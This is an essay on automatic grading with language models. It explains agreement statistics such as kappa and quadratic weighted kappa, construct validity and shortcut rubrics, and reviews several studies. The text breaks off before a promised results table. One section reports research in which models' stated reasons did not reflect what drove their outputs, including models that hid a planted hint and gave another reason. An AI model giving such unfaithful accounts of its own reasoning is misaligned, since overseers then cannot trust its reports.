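# Why a rubric that produces accurate automatic grades may still be the wrong rubric

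## Rubrics, agreement with human marks, and validity

A rubric is a written statement of what earns credit on a task and how much. Teachers and examination boards write rubrics so that different people mark the same answer in the same way. In the last few years, researchers and testing organisations have also begun using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to mark answers with a rubric included in their instructions.

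People usually judge a rubric for automatic grading by having a model use it to score answers that people have already marked, then measuring how closely the two sets of scores match. A close match shows that this model, with this rubric, came near these marks on these answers, but the match can be excellent even when the rubric describes the wrong thing.

The grader is the language model that applies a rubric. A human marker is a person who does the same job, and human marks are the scores they give. Scoring accuracy is how closely the grader's scores match human marks on a given set of answers. Rubric correctness is how well the rubric's criteria and weights credit all of the knowledge or skill being assessed and nothing else.

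### How a language model grades with a rubric

With an analytic rubric, the marker scores separate criteria and adds up the scores. A holistic rubric describes whole levels of performance, and the marker picks the level that fits. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds for one item from a middle-school science test. In the item, someone drops a red-coated chocolate candy into each of three dishes of water, one cooled, one heated and one at room temperature. The student has to construct a model of what happens to the particles of water and dye.

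The holistic rubric for this item has three levels. An answer is Proficient if it fully identifies both kinds of particle and their motion and describes water molecules moving faster at higher temperatures, Developing if it identifies them only partially, and Beginning if it does not identify them at all. The analytic rubric has four rules, which cover how fast the molecules move at each temperature, whether the key identifies the particles, whether the key identifies their motion, and whether the answer is a meaningful sentence. The last rule has more to do with writing than with heat, and we can't tell from a table of scores whether it belongs in the rubric.

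To have a model grade responses, someone writes a prompt, which is the text the model takes as input. The template that Wu and colleagues used first assigns the model the role of an impartial middle school science educator. The instructions are to give a short explanation and then one of the three levels in a fixed format. The task description, the rubric and a sample response with its true score follow, and the response to grade comes last.

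*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt that researchers at ETS, a testing organisation, used with OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompt uses tags to separate the task, the rubric and the answer, and GPT-4 had to give a score and three reasons. The prompt also contains two instructions that are not in the rubric. GPT-4 had to give 0 to any answer that was off topic or wholly insufficient, "the rubric notwithstanding", and to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher.

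The scores from that prompt therefore depend on both the rubric and some extra rules. Casabianca and colleagues point out that small differences in a prompt's wording can change the output a lot, and that the order of its tasks can matter too. Whoever runs the grader also chooses the model, its settings, and whether to include sample answers. Two teams could use the same rubric and report different accuracy.

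Engineers fitted older scoring engines to predict human ratings from features of the text. A prompted model isn't fitted to human marks unless someone trains it further on marked answers, so someone has to check afterwards how well its marks agree with human ones.

### Kappa and its weighted form

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and the human marker give the same score. Some of those matches come by luck. If a marker passes half the answers and a grader passes half of them at random, they will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

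$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each marker awards each score. For right-or-wrong marking, $p_e$ is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

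Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three language models score 996 short science answers and compared the results with the dataset's official labels of correct and incorrect. The models matched the labels on 83 to 85 per cent of the answers, but kappa was only 0.49 to 0.59. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the answers were labelled correct, so a grader that failed every answer would have matched about three quarters of the labels.

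On a scale with several levels, a miss by three levels is worse than a miss by one, and plain kappa treats them alike. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the square of the gap. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for data-science agents that includes an essay-scoring task, defines it this way:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

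$N$ is the number of levels, and $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that got score $i$ from the human marker and score $j$ from the grader. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of times the human marker gave $i$, multiplied by the number of times the grader gave $j$, divided by the total number of answers. On a four-level scale, a disagreement of one level has weight 1/9 and a disagreement of three levels has weight 1. If every disagreement has weight 1, as is the case with only two levels, the formula reduces to plain kappa.

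*How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) prints the formula without the division by the total. Anyone who used that formula as printed on 100 answers would get 0.99 for a grader at chance level.

An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Human markers sort 90 answers into three levels, 30 in each. Two graders each misplace six answers at every level, so each agrees with the human markers on 72 of the 90 and has a plain kappa of 0.70. One grader is never off by more than one level, and its QWK is 0.84. The other confuses the top and bottom levels in 12 of its 18 misses, and its QWK is 0.57.

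QWK is the most common measure in research on automatic essay scoring. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in which language models scored essays. Of these, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. The most common grader was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Li and colleagues could take a QWK from 38 of the studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. For another 22, they used correlation instead, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation can be high even when agreement is low. For example, a grader that always marks one point too low correlates perfectly with the human marks but never matches them.

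By a common convention, a QWK above 0.8 counts as very good or almost perfect agreement, and testing organisations set minimum values that a scoring system has to reach. But QWK depends on the sample as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader wrongly fails three answers out of 100 and wrongly passes another three. It matches the human marks on 94 answers, but its kappa is 0.88 if 50 of the 100 answers are correct and 0.67 if 90 are. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also reports the share of scores within one point of each other, because the human and model scores in its data both bunched around their means. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) criticises QWK's quadratic penalty for being fixed, so that a gap of one level receives the same penalty whether the rubric describes a trivial difference there or the difference between understanding and not understanding.

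### Construct and validity

These formulas do not take into account what the answers were supposed to demonstrate. In educational measurement, a construct is the knowledge or skill that a task should measure, and validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of scores. Both definitions follow the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint manual of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. A joint committee is now revising that edition.

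The 2014 edition treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. Scores on one mathematics test may be good evidence for placing students in their next course but poor evidence for judging their teachers. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), had already argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the people answering and the setting as well as on the questions. He also held that no simple correlation between test scores and an outside criterion was sufficient for validation.

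Strictly, "a valid rubric" is shorthand for a rubric whose scores, from a particular grader on a particular kind of answer, support a stated interpretation for a stated use. The rubric has no validity apart from these conditions, so the same rubric might be good enough for quick feedback in class but far from good enough to decide who passes the year.

Messick names two faults an assessment can have. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow, so part of the construct earns no credit. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct, such as the length or style of an answer. This variance can take the form of irrelevant difficulty, which lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers cannot show what they know. It can also take the form of irrelevant easiness, which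 raises scores, as when a clue in the wording of a question lets people answer correctly without the skill being tested. Messick thought that every assessment has both faults to some extent, so it is useful to ask how much of each a rubric has.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people disagree about it, so nobody can call a rubric correct or incorrect until someone has said what the task is for. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards of the time described. Similarly, the candy item's rule about a meaningful sentence can stay if the item measures scientific explanation, but is out of place if it measures understanding of particle motion.

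### From agreement to correctness

Agreement with human marks tests the rubric, the grader, the human marks and the sample of answers together. High agreement means that the combination worked. To conclude that the rubric is correct, one must also assume that the grader applied it, that the human marks reflect the construct being assessed, and that the sample contains answers that alternative rubrics would mark differently.

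Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, come closest to this argument in print, although they write about rubrics for grading AI systems. They object that judging a rubric by its downstream results conflates the rubric with the judge that applies it. They add that such tests are insensitive to the failure they consider most important, a rubric that is consistent and easy to interpret but measures the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues remark in passing that a rubric can improve grading without being correct.

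In an invented example, a teacher asks 100 students why a balloon shrinks when it cools. The correct answer is that the air particles inside slow down and hit the rubber less hard and less often, so the pressure inside drops and the outside air pushes the balloon in until the pressures balance. Human markers, who are assumed to be always right, mark 50 answers correct and 50 incorrect.

Rubric A gives credit for the word "particles", which appears in 48 of the 50 correct answers and 4 of the 50 incorrect ones. Rubric B gives credit for the right explanation, but the grader applies it imperfectly, missing 3 correct answers and crediting 3 incorrect ones. Both rubrics agree with the human marks on 94 of the 100 answers. Chance agreement is 0.5 because the human markers passed exactly half the answers, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88 for both rubrics.

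In a second class, more students have learned the vocabulary but not the physics. Some write that the particles shrink in the cold, others that they leak out. Of the 50 incorrect answers, 30 contain the word, and everything else is the same as in the first class.

| Rubric and class | Correct answers credited (of 50) | Incorrect answers credited (of 50) | Agreements (of 100) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
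| Rubric A, first class | 48 | 4 | 94 | 0.88 |
| Rubric B, first class | 47 | 3 | 94 | 0.88 |
| Rubric A, second class | 48 | 30 | 68 | 0.36 |
| Rubric B, second class | 47 | 3 | 94 | 0.88 |

Rubric A was just as wrong in the first class, but few answers there exposed the problem. It relied on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the human mark but isn't what the mark is meant to reward. The rubric has both of Messick's faults. It gives no marks for the explanation itself, which is underrepresentation. Students get a mark for including the right noun, which is irrelevant easiness, while the two students who explained everything correctly in terms of "molecules" or "the air" faced an irrelevant difficulty.

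The six errors under Rubric B come from the grader, so a better model would remove them, but the six under Rubric A come from the rubric itself, and even a flawless grader would reproduce them.

#### Answers that separate one rubric from another

When answers are marked right or wrong, two rubrics can differ in how often they agree with human marks only because of answers they score differently. If they score five answers in a sample of 100 differently, their agreement rates can differ by at most five percentage points, however differently they describe the construct. A larger sample of similar answers would only give a more precise estimate of this small difference.

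It helps to test a rubric on answers whose wording is a poor guide to whether they are correct. Zhao and Li observe that a student can use the reference answer's vocabulary and still get the scientific relation wrong, while another can express the right idea in different words. Their dataset, SciEntsBank, labels contradictory answers separately from incomplete or irrelevant ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, their graders gave correct answers an average of 3.08 and contradictory ones 1.27. This is some evidence that the scores depended on more than shared words, and a count of correct and incorrect labels would not have shown this difference. If a sample has no such answers, researchers can create them for a perturbation test, changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score moves as it should.

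#### Whether the grader applied the rubric

A capable language model already has plenty of information about why balloons shrink, so it might mark answers well by ignoring a poor rubric. People would then wrongly attribute the accurate marks to the rubric. The 2014 *Standards* call for similar evidence about whether human judges apply the intended criteria or let something like handwriting influence them.

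The most direct way to check whether graders use a rubric is to remove it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a powerful model turns an exam into a rubric once, and small, cheap models then do the grading. With the rubric, the choice of grader accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variance in scores. Without it, scores rose and the graders agreed less. This suggests that these graders were using the rubric, but it does not show that all of the rubric was correct. Nearly all of the effect came from the official answer, so other parts of the rubric could have been badly written without changing the scores much.

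Graders can also apply a rubric in a way nobody intended. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (2024) reports that when the worked reasoning in a prompt for grading science answers became too detailed, the model counted the word "because" as reasoning. It also counted a mention of "arrow size" as a correct use of the idea, even when the student had not connected the arrows to the right scientific process. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and this error may be rarer now. Still, if most students who wrote "because" went on to give a reason, the error would barely have affected the agreement figures.

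Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores on 123 essays from the TOEFL, an English test, correlated at 0.79 with those of a second human marker, while the two human markers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.70. They wrote that these figures do not demonstrate that the reasons for such strong agreement are appropriate.

#### Whether the human marks reflect the construct

Li and colleagues note that most studies use human ratings as the benchmark, which is limited because human markers disagree with each other. This disagreement is mostly a nuisance. If the markers' errors are random, they lower agreement for every rubric, good or bad.

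Errors that the markers share are more dangerous, because they favour whichever rubric has the same error. Suppose the balloon markers were in a hurry and passed any answer with the word "particles" in it. Rubric A would then match all 100 marks, with a kappa of 1, and Rubric B would show lower agreement because it graded the answers correctly.

Li and colleagues trace automatic scoring back to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted human essay scores from word count, sentence length and punctuation. A rubric that rewarded long essays with plenty of commas would agree with human marks to the extent that those features predict them. The agreement figure would be the same whether long essays tend to be better, which makes length a shortcut for judging quality, or markers partly reward length itself, which contaminates the marks.

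According to the 2014 *Standards*, a strong relationship between employment test scores and later job performance is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test, because one must also ask whether the measure of job performance is appropriate and meaningful. The same question applies to the human marks against which automatic grades are checked.

#### What poor agreement shows

Low agreement does not reliably show that a rubric is wrong, either. If a weaker grader applies Rubric B, missing 15 of the correct balloon answers and crediting 15 incorrect ones, the number of agreements falls to 70 and kappa to 0.40. Anyone choosing a rubric by kappa on the first class would then reject the correct one and keep the one that gives credit for using a particular word.

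Sometimes the human mark is wrong. In the 2024 science study, the lead author, who had not helped to write the rubric or score the answers, reviewed all 22 cases in which the model and the human coder disagreed, and sided with the model in three. The comparison also revealed limitations in the original rubric for one open-ended question. Someone had to read the answers to tell the model's errors, the coder's errors and the rubric's weaknesses apart.

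## Science items where a language model wrote the rubric

In a paper that first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025, Wu and colleagues at the University of Georgia measured rubric quality separately from scoring accuracy. They had a language model write rubrics for science items, checked how closely the model's rules matched the rules people had written for the same items, and then had the model grade student answers with each rubric. They object that earlier studies compared only grades. They argue that a grader whose marks match the human marks exactly may still have reached them in a way no teacher would expect.

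### Matching the model's rules to the human ones

The study uses twelve written items from assessment tasks for middle-school students, mostly in physics. One task requires a particle model that predicts how the temperature and average kinetic energy of a substance change when thermal energy moves into or out of it. Human markers had graded every answer on a scale of two or three levels, such as Beginning, Developing and Proficient. For each item, Wu and colleagues drew 100 graded answers at random, balanced across the levels.

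Mixtral-8x7B, a model Mistral released in late 2023, both wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. It was instructed to write a minimum set of rules that together describe what the task requires, with each rule covering one required action. Wu and colleagues varied the rest of the prompt. In some runs it included the human-written analytic rubric for one other item as an example. In others it included the rubrics for all eleven other items, either alone or with one addition, which was the human-written holistic rubric for the item itself or up to five student answers with their human marks.

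To compare two rubrics, they used a smaller language model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. One of Mixtral's rules counted as correct if it reached 0.6 against any human rule. Precision is the share of Mixtral's rules that match a human rule, and recall is the share of human rules that match one of Mixtral's. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

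Suppose an item has four human-written rules and Mixtral writes three, two of which each match a different human rule. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. The human rubrics had only 2.25 rules on average, so one extra match can move an item's F1 from 0.5 to 1.

Matching rules by meaning is imprecise. For an item about a ball, one human rule was that the air particles inside move faster when thermal energy enters the ball. Mixtral wrote that at the lower temperature the air molecules move slower and take up less space, so the ball looks less inflated. The matching model counted this as an error. Wu and colleagues accept that the two rules are scientifically analogous, but they see a reason to prefer the human one, because a student who can describe cooling may not know what happens on heating. Some of the shortfall in F1 therefore comes from differences in wording or direction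 rather than mistakes in the physics.

### A much worse rubric with almost the same accuracy

These are the averages over the twelve items:

| Rubric in the grading prompt | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scoring accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Human-written | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.4 |
| Mixtral's, from one example rubric | 3.25 | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 49.2 |
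| Mixtral's, from eleven example rubrics | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.4 |
| Mixtral's, from eleven examples and the holistic rubric | 2.75 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral's, from eleven examples and graded answers | 3.33 | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.4 |

Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and accuracy and conclude that better rubrics make for more accurate grading. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Here each list has six entries, one per row of the table, and the orders differ only in that the human rubric and the best of Mixtral's rubrics swap places at the top. With $d$ for the difference in rank and $n$ for the number of rows,

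$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.943$$

Two of the six points are fixed in advance, because F1 is 0 without a rubric and, by definition, 1 for the human rubric. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences. When Wu and colleagues added graded answers to the eleven example rubrics, F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.350, a statistically significant drop, while accuracy fell by one percentage point, or 12 answers out of 1,200. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to suspect that adding graded answers had moved the rubrics much further from the human ones.

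Compared with grading without a rubric, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 15.6 points. The rubrics made from graded answers raised it by 13.6 points, or 87 per cent as much, even though two-thirds of their rules matched no human-written rule. These rubrics were not worthless, since about half of the human rules had a match in them and the matching model made mistakes. But most of the benefit of having a rubric came from something that a largely wrong rubric also provided.

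The grader, Mixtral, was also very weak. On a balanced sample, giving every answer the same level would be right a third of the time on a three-level item and half the time on a two-level item. Mixtral did no better than that without a rubric, at 34.8 per cent, and reached only about 50 per cent with one. A grader this weak obscures the differences between rubrics, so a stronger model might have shown a larger gap between the good and bad ones.

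Mixtral graded most accurately with the rubrics it wrote after seeing the holistic rubric, marking about 50 more answers correctly than with the human rubrics. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows rules better when they are in its own style. Another possible reason is that the holistic rubric describes the levels that humans assigned as marks, so Mixtral's rubrics may have kept some information about where one level ends and the next begins. Someone choosing rubrics by accuracy would have rejected the human ones, which the study treats as correct. The same risk arises when researchers rewrite an essay rubric until its scores match human marks.

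The no-rubric result casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' description of their method as uncovering the rubrics that language models use to score. Mixtral could write rules that mostly matched the human ones, but its marks were at chance level when those rules were absent from the prompt, so it evidently had not been following them already.

### Rules that reward the right words

Wu and colleagues sorted Mixtral's incorrect rules by what was wrong with them. They used only the nine items for which it wrote no incorrect rules when its prompt included the holistic rubric, and examined its errors on those items under other prompts. (With the holistic rubric, its average precision over all twelve items was 0.782, so nearly every rule it wrote for the other three must have been wrong.) When the prompt included a single example rubric, a large share of the errors were rules like the one about the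 cooling ball, which had the right idea but not the expected wording. When the prompt included graded answers, most of the incorrect rules contained no reasoning for a student to get right.

One item asks students to explain how their model shows that transferring thermal energy to water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. When given example rubrics from one or all eleven of the other items, Mixtral wrote a fully correct rubric. When also given graded answers, it wrote rules requiring that the student's model "shows the water molecules before and after heating" and that it shows their kinetic energy before and after heating. A student could satisfy both rules while claiming that the molecules slow down when the water is heated.

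Graded answers lead a model towards such rules because a few marks cannot rule them out. Suppose that three of the five answers are good and mention kinetic energy, while two are poor and don't. The rules "mentions kinetic energy" and "explains that the molecules move faster as the water gets hotter" both predict all five marks, but the phrase is easier to find. The University of Georgia's account of the research says that the reliance on shortcuts was strongest when the graded examples came without explanations of their marks. Explaining the marks would distinguish the two rules by stating what earned the credit.

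The shortcut also works, at least at first. Wu and colleagues point out that students who use these keywords have probably described the right chain of reasoning, which would explain why accuracy hardly moved. They worry that students who find out about the shortcut could write the keywords and leave out the reasoning. Answers like that ruined the keyword rubric's agreement in the balloon example. Wu and colleagues did not test answers that had the keywords but not the logic, so the size of the effect on these items is unknown.

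Xiaoming Zhai, the corresponding author, describes a related problem he calls "over-inferring". When a student mentions a rise in temperature, the model infers that the student knows the particles move faster. Unlike the keyword rules, over-inferring is a fault in the grader and could occur even with a perfect rubric.

### The human rubric as the standard

These F1 values were all calculated on the assumption that the human rubrics are right, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation in the revised paper. The assumption may not hold for the candy item. Of its four human rules, one is about how fast the molecules move at each temperature and two are about the key to the student's model. The fourth requires the answer to be a meaningful sentence, which is not part of the item's stated learning goal. If Mixtral had written only the other three rules, its precision would have been 1 and its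 recall 0.75, and its F1 would have been 0.86 instead of 1 because it omitted a rule that arguably should not be there.

F1 also gives every rule the same weight. A rubric missing only the rule about speed and temperature would get the same 0.86, even though that is the only rule about the physics the item tests. If the marking also weights the four human rules equally, a student who thinks molecules move faster in cold water can still get credit for three of them by drawing a complete key and writing a clear sentence.

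The human rubric can be defended. A scientific model that no one can read is a poor one, so asking for a key is reasonable, and a marker may need a full sentence to tell what a student means. But these arguments are about what the item should measure, and the number of matching rules cannot settle them. F1 measures resemblance to the human rubric, so it is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the human rubric credits the right things.

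### Better graders since Mixtral

Mixtral's accuracy is now out of date. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-flash made the right decision on 89 per cent of rubric items in one course and over 99 per cent in another, and most of the errors came from misreading the handwriting. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored essays from Estonian national exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters. These tasks differ from the Georgia items, so the figures are not directly comparable. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, agreed well with experts when marking science answers right or wrong, but less well as the rubric gained levels.

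Language models seem to have improved less at writing rubrics than at grading. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of rubrics for judging AI output, models that saw no examples wrote broadly sensible criteria. But the criteria were generic, under-specified and only moderately similar to human ones. Showing the models rubrics for similar questions helped, as it had helped Mixtral.

A better grader can also make it harder to tell from agreement with humans whether the rubric is any good. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of written answers to detective cases, compared several automatic grading set-ups with human graders in order to choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the case solution but no rubric, gave the same grade as a human on 86.5 per cent of answers. Adding a rubric that GPT-4.1 had written with the solution in view raised this to 86.8 per cent, and adding one it had written without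 the solution raised it to 87.4. Human graders agreed with each other on 88.6 per cent. Reordering the parts of the original prompt lowered agreement by 1.3 points, more than either rubric added. The benchmark adopted the rubric written without the solution, which is reasonable if the aim is only to get grades, but a gain of 0.9 points gives almost no information about whether that rubric's criteria are right.

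### Matching scores with different reasons

Researchers have since studied the reasons graders give for their scores, usually called rationales. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models score emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese for an exam task. One certified rater had also written a rationale for each score. To compare the rationales, Hua and colleagues turned each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

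| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the human rater's, about as well as the two human raters' scores agreed with each other. Gemini 1.5's scores agreed worst, yet GPT-4o's reasons were no more similar to the rater's than Gemini's were. OpenAI's o1 had middling agreement on scores, but when its score matched the rater's, its reasons were the most similar.

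Hua and colleagues conclude that a model's reasons are more similar to the rater's when their scores match. But in their results, six of the seven models gave reasons closer to the rater's when the scores were one point apart. I don't think 30 emails are enough to support the opposite conclusion either.

 Cosine similarity also picks up vocabulary and style, so two raters could give the same reason in different words and get a low figure.

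A grader's reasons can also fit its own scores without resembling human reasons. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, had models from the GPT and Llama families score and comment on more than 5,000 essays. Essays that received more praise generally received higher scores, so a teacher who read the comments next to the scores would have found them consistent. But agreement with human raters was fairly weak. The models were more generous than people to short or underdeveloped essays, and harsher on longer ones with minor language errors.

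### Graders that find the error and still give the marks

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had four models grade them with a step-by-step rubric. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score exactly on 38 per cent of answers and was off by two points or more on 26 per cent. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82 per cent and never differed by two points or more.

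One question required the student to simplify a trigonometric function and use the result in several later parts. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the mistake and labelled it a major error, but gave credit for later steps that were reasonable given the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both problems and awarded 10 points, while the expert awarded 5.

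A third student wrote the correct sides of a triangle after the words "By the Law of Cosines" but showed no algebra. Gemini gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. Gemini's explanation was that these words implied the student had done the missing step. This is the same over-inferring that Zhai reported, in a much stronger model.

Mao and colleagues chose these examples for their large gaps, but they also classified all 64 answers on which Gemini's grade differed from the expert's by at least two points. The disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error in 26 answers, logical gaps in 20, and missing steps or unusual presentation in 18. They conclude from the examples that detecting errors is less of a problem than deciding how many points to deduct for them.

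That problem comes partly from the rubric. Many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake, but a grader cannot know whether to do so unless someone tells it. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The model often found the mistake but marked it more harshly than the teaching assistants did, probably because the rubric left room to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". A general tendency towards leniency or severity cannot explain both results, since the graders were too lenient in one study and too severe in the other, but a rubric that doesn't state how severely to mark errors could.

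Clearer instructions may not be enough, though. Mao and colleagues tried three other prompts with Gemini, and exact agreement stayed between 35 and 39 per cent. Even with two graded answers to the same problem added to the prompt, both Gemini and Qwen remained below 40 per cent. Whether the answers came from real students made a larger difference. When language models played the students and answered the same problems, Gemini matched the experts exactly on 68 per cent of their answers, compared with 38 per cent of the real ones. A team that tested its rubric only on synthetic answers would have overestimated how well it works on students' answers.

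### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking a language model why it gave a score is not a reliable way to check the rubric, because the reasons it gives may not have produced the score. The model writes its output in order, and each word can depend only on the words before it, so an explanation written after the score cannot have influenced it. Mao and colleagues asked for the reasons first, which lets the reasons influence the score but does not ensure that they determine it.

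Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how explanations respond to irrelevant information. They showed five small open models two summaries with equivalent content and changed only the labels attributing each one to a language model or an older program. The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Mistral-7B's wording leaned towards a misleading label in about four in ten such cases, compared with at most one in ten for three of the other models. These rates may not apply to current graders, because the models have only seven to nine billion parameters and the task was comparing summaries. The experiment does show that a model can give different reasons for the same verdict, in which case at least some of those reasons were not needed to reach it.

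Another approach is to plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to leave out something it would normally mention, then asked the model why it had left this out. The study sorted the replies into those that disclosed the hint, made up another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the hints affected the answers and the models tended not to disclose this.

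Having a second model review the reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a benchmark, RGDT-Bench, on which model judges did little better than chance at detecting incomplete justifications for decisions that were supposed to follow rules.

More informative tests change the grader's input and measure the effect on the score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), which concerns rubrics for teaching quality, deletes sentences from lesson transcripts. If a rationale cites certain sentences as important, deleting them should change the score more than deleting others.

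Another test is to edit the rubric and see whether the marks change to match. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team that includes researchers from the exam board AQA, did this with a small grading model trained in two stages. After the first stage, the model responded to the edits more reliably than any other system in the comparison. The second stage raised its average QWK on a set of Chinese school subjects from 0.78 to 0.79, but the model kept most but not all of that responsiveness. The version that agreed best with the human marks was therefore not the one that followed the mark scheme most closely.

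## Essay rubrics rewritten to match human scores

Mixtral wrote each of its science rubrics in a single attempt. Wu and colleagues measured how well the rubrics worked but did not use the results to improve them. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, built a program that uses scoring results to improve an essay rubric. A model rewrites the rubric repeatedly, and the program keeps a new version only if it moves the grader's scores closer to the human ones. Anything that raises agreement with the human scores can therefore end up in the rubric, regardless of why it works.

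### The rewriting loop

The essays came from two widely used collections. ASAP dates from a 2012 competition in automatic essay scoring. Harada and colleagues used only the essays answering the first of its eight questions, which human markers had scored from 1 to 6. TOEFL11 contains 12,100 essays by learners of English, answering eight questions. Experts scored these on five levels, but the collection includes only a low, medium or high mark for each essay.

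The program needs a starting rubric and 200 marked essays. One model both grades the essays and rewrites the rubric. The program gives the model its errors from the first 100 essays, then tests each new rubric on the other 100, the validation essays.

1. The model scores the validation essays with the starting rubric, and the program records the QWK.
2. The program draws ten essays from the first 100. The model scores them with the current rubric and writes a reason for each score.
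3. The model receives the ten essays again, with its scores, its reasons and the human marks, which the prompt calls the "desired" scores. It has to look for patterns behind the right and wrong scores and write a new rubric.
4. The model scores the validation essays with the new rubric. If QWK has risen, the new rubric replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run ten times.

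There were three such runs for each combination of model and starting rubric, so the winning rubric was the best of up to 30 rewrites. The final test used 179 ASAP essays and 1,100 TOEFL11 essays that had not been used in the loop.

Harada and colleagues compare the loop to the meetings in which human markers score sample essays, discuss their differences and agree on how to read the criteria. Markers in those meetings can argue that an original mark was wrong, but in the loop, every human mark counts as correct and only the rubric can change. The marks also come without reasons, so the model has to guess what earned them, as Mixtral did when its prompt included graded answers. The rewriting prompt instructs the model to produce a rubric that will help the grader "perform better", but not to consider what the essay question is meant to measure.

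### A one-line rubric overtakes the official one

The loop started from three different rubrics. One was the official scoring guide and another was a shortened version of it. The third was a single line, which for ASAP told the grader only to judge the essay by its content and give it a score from 1 to 6. These are the QWK values on the test essays:

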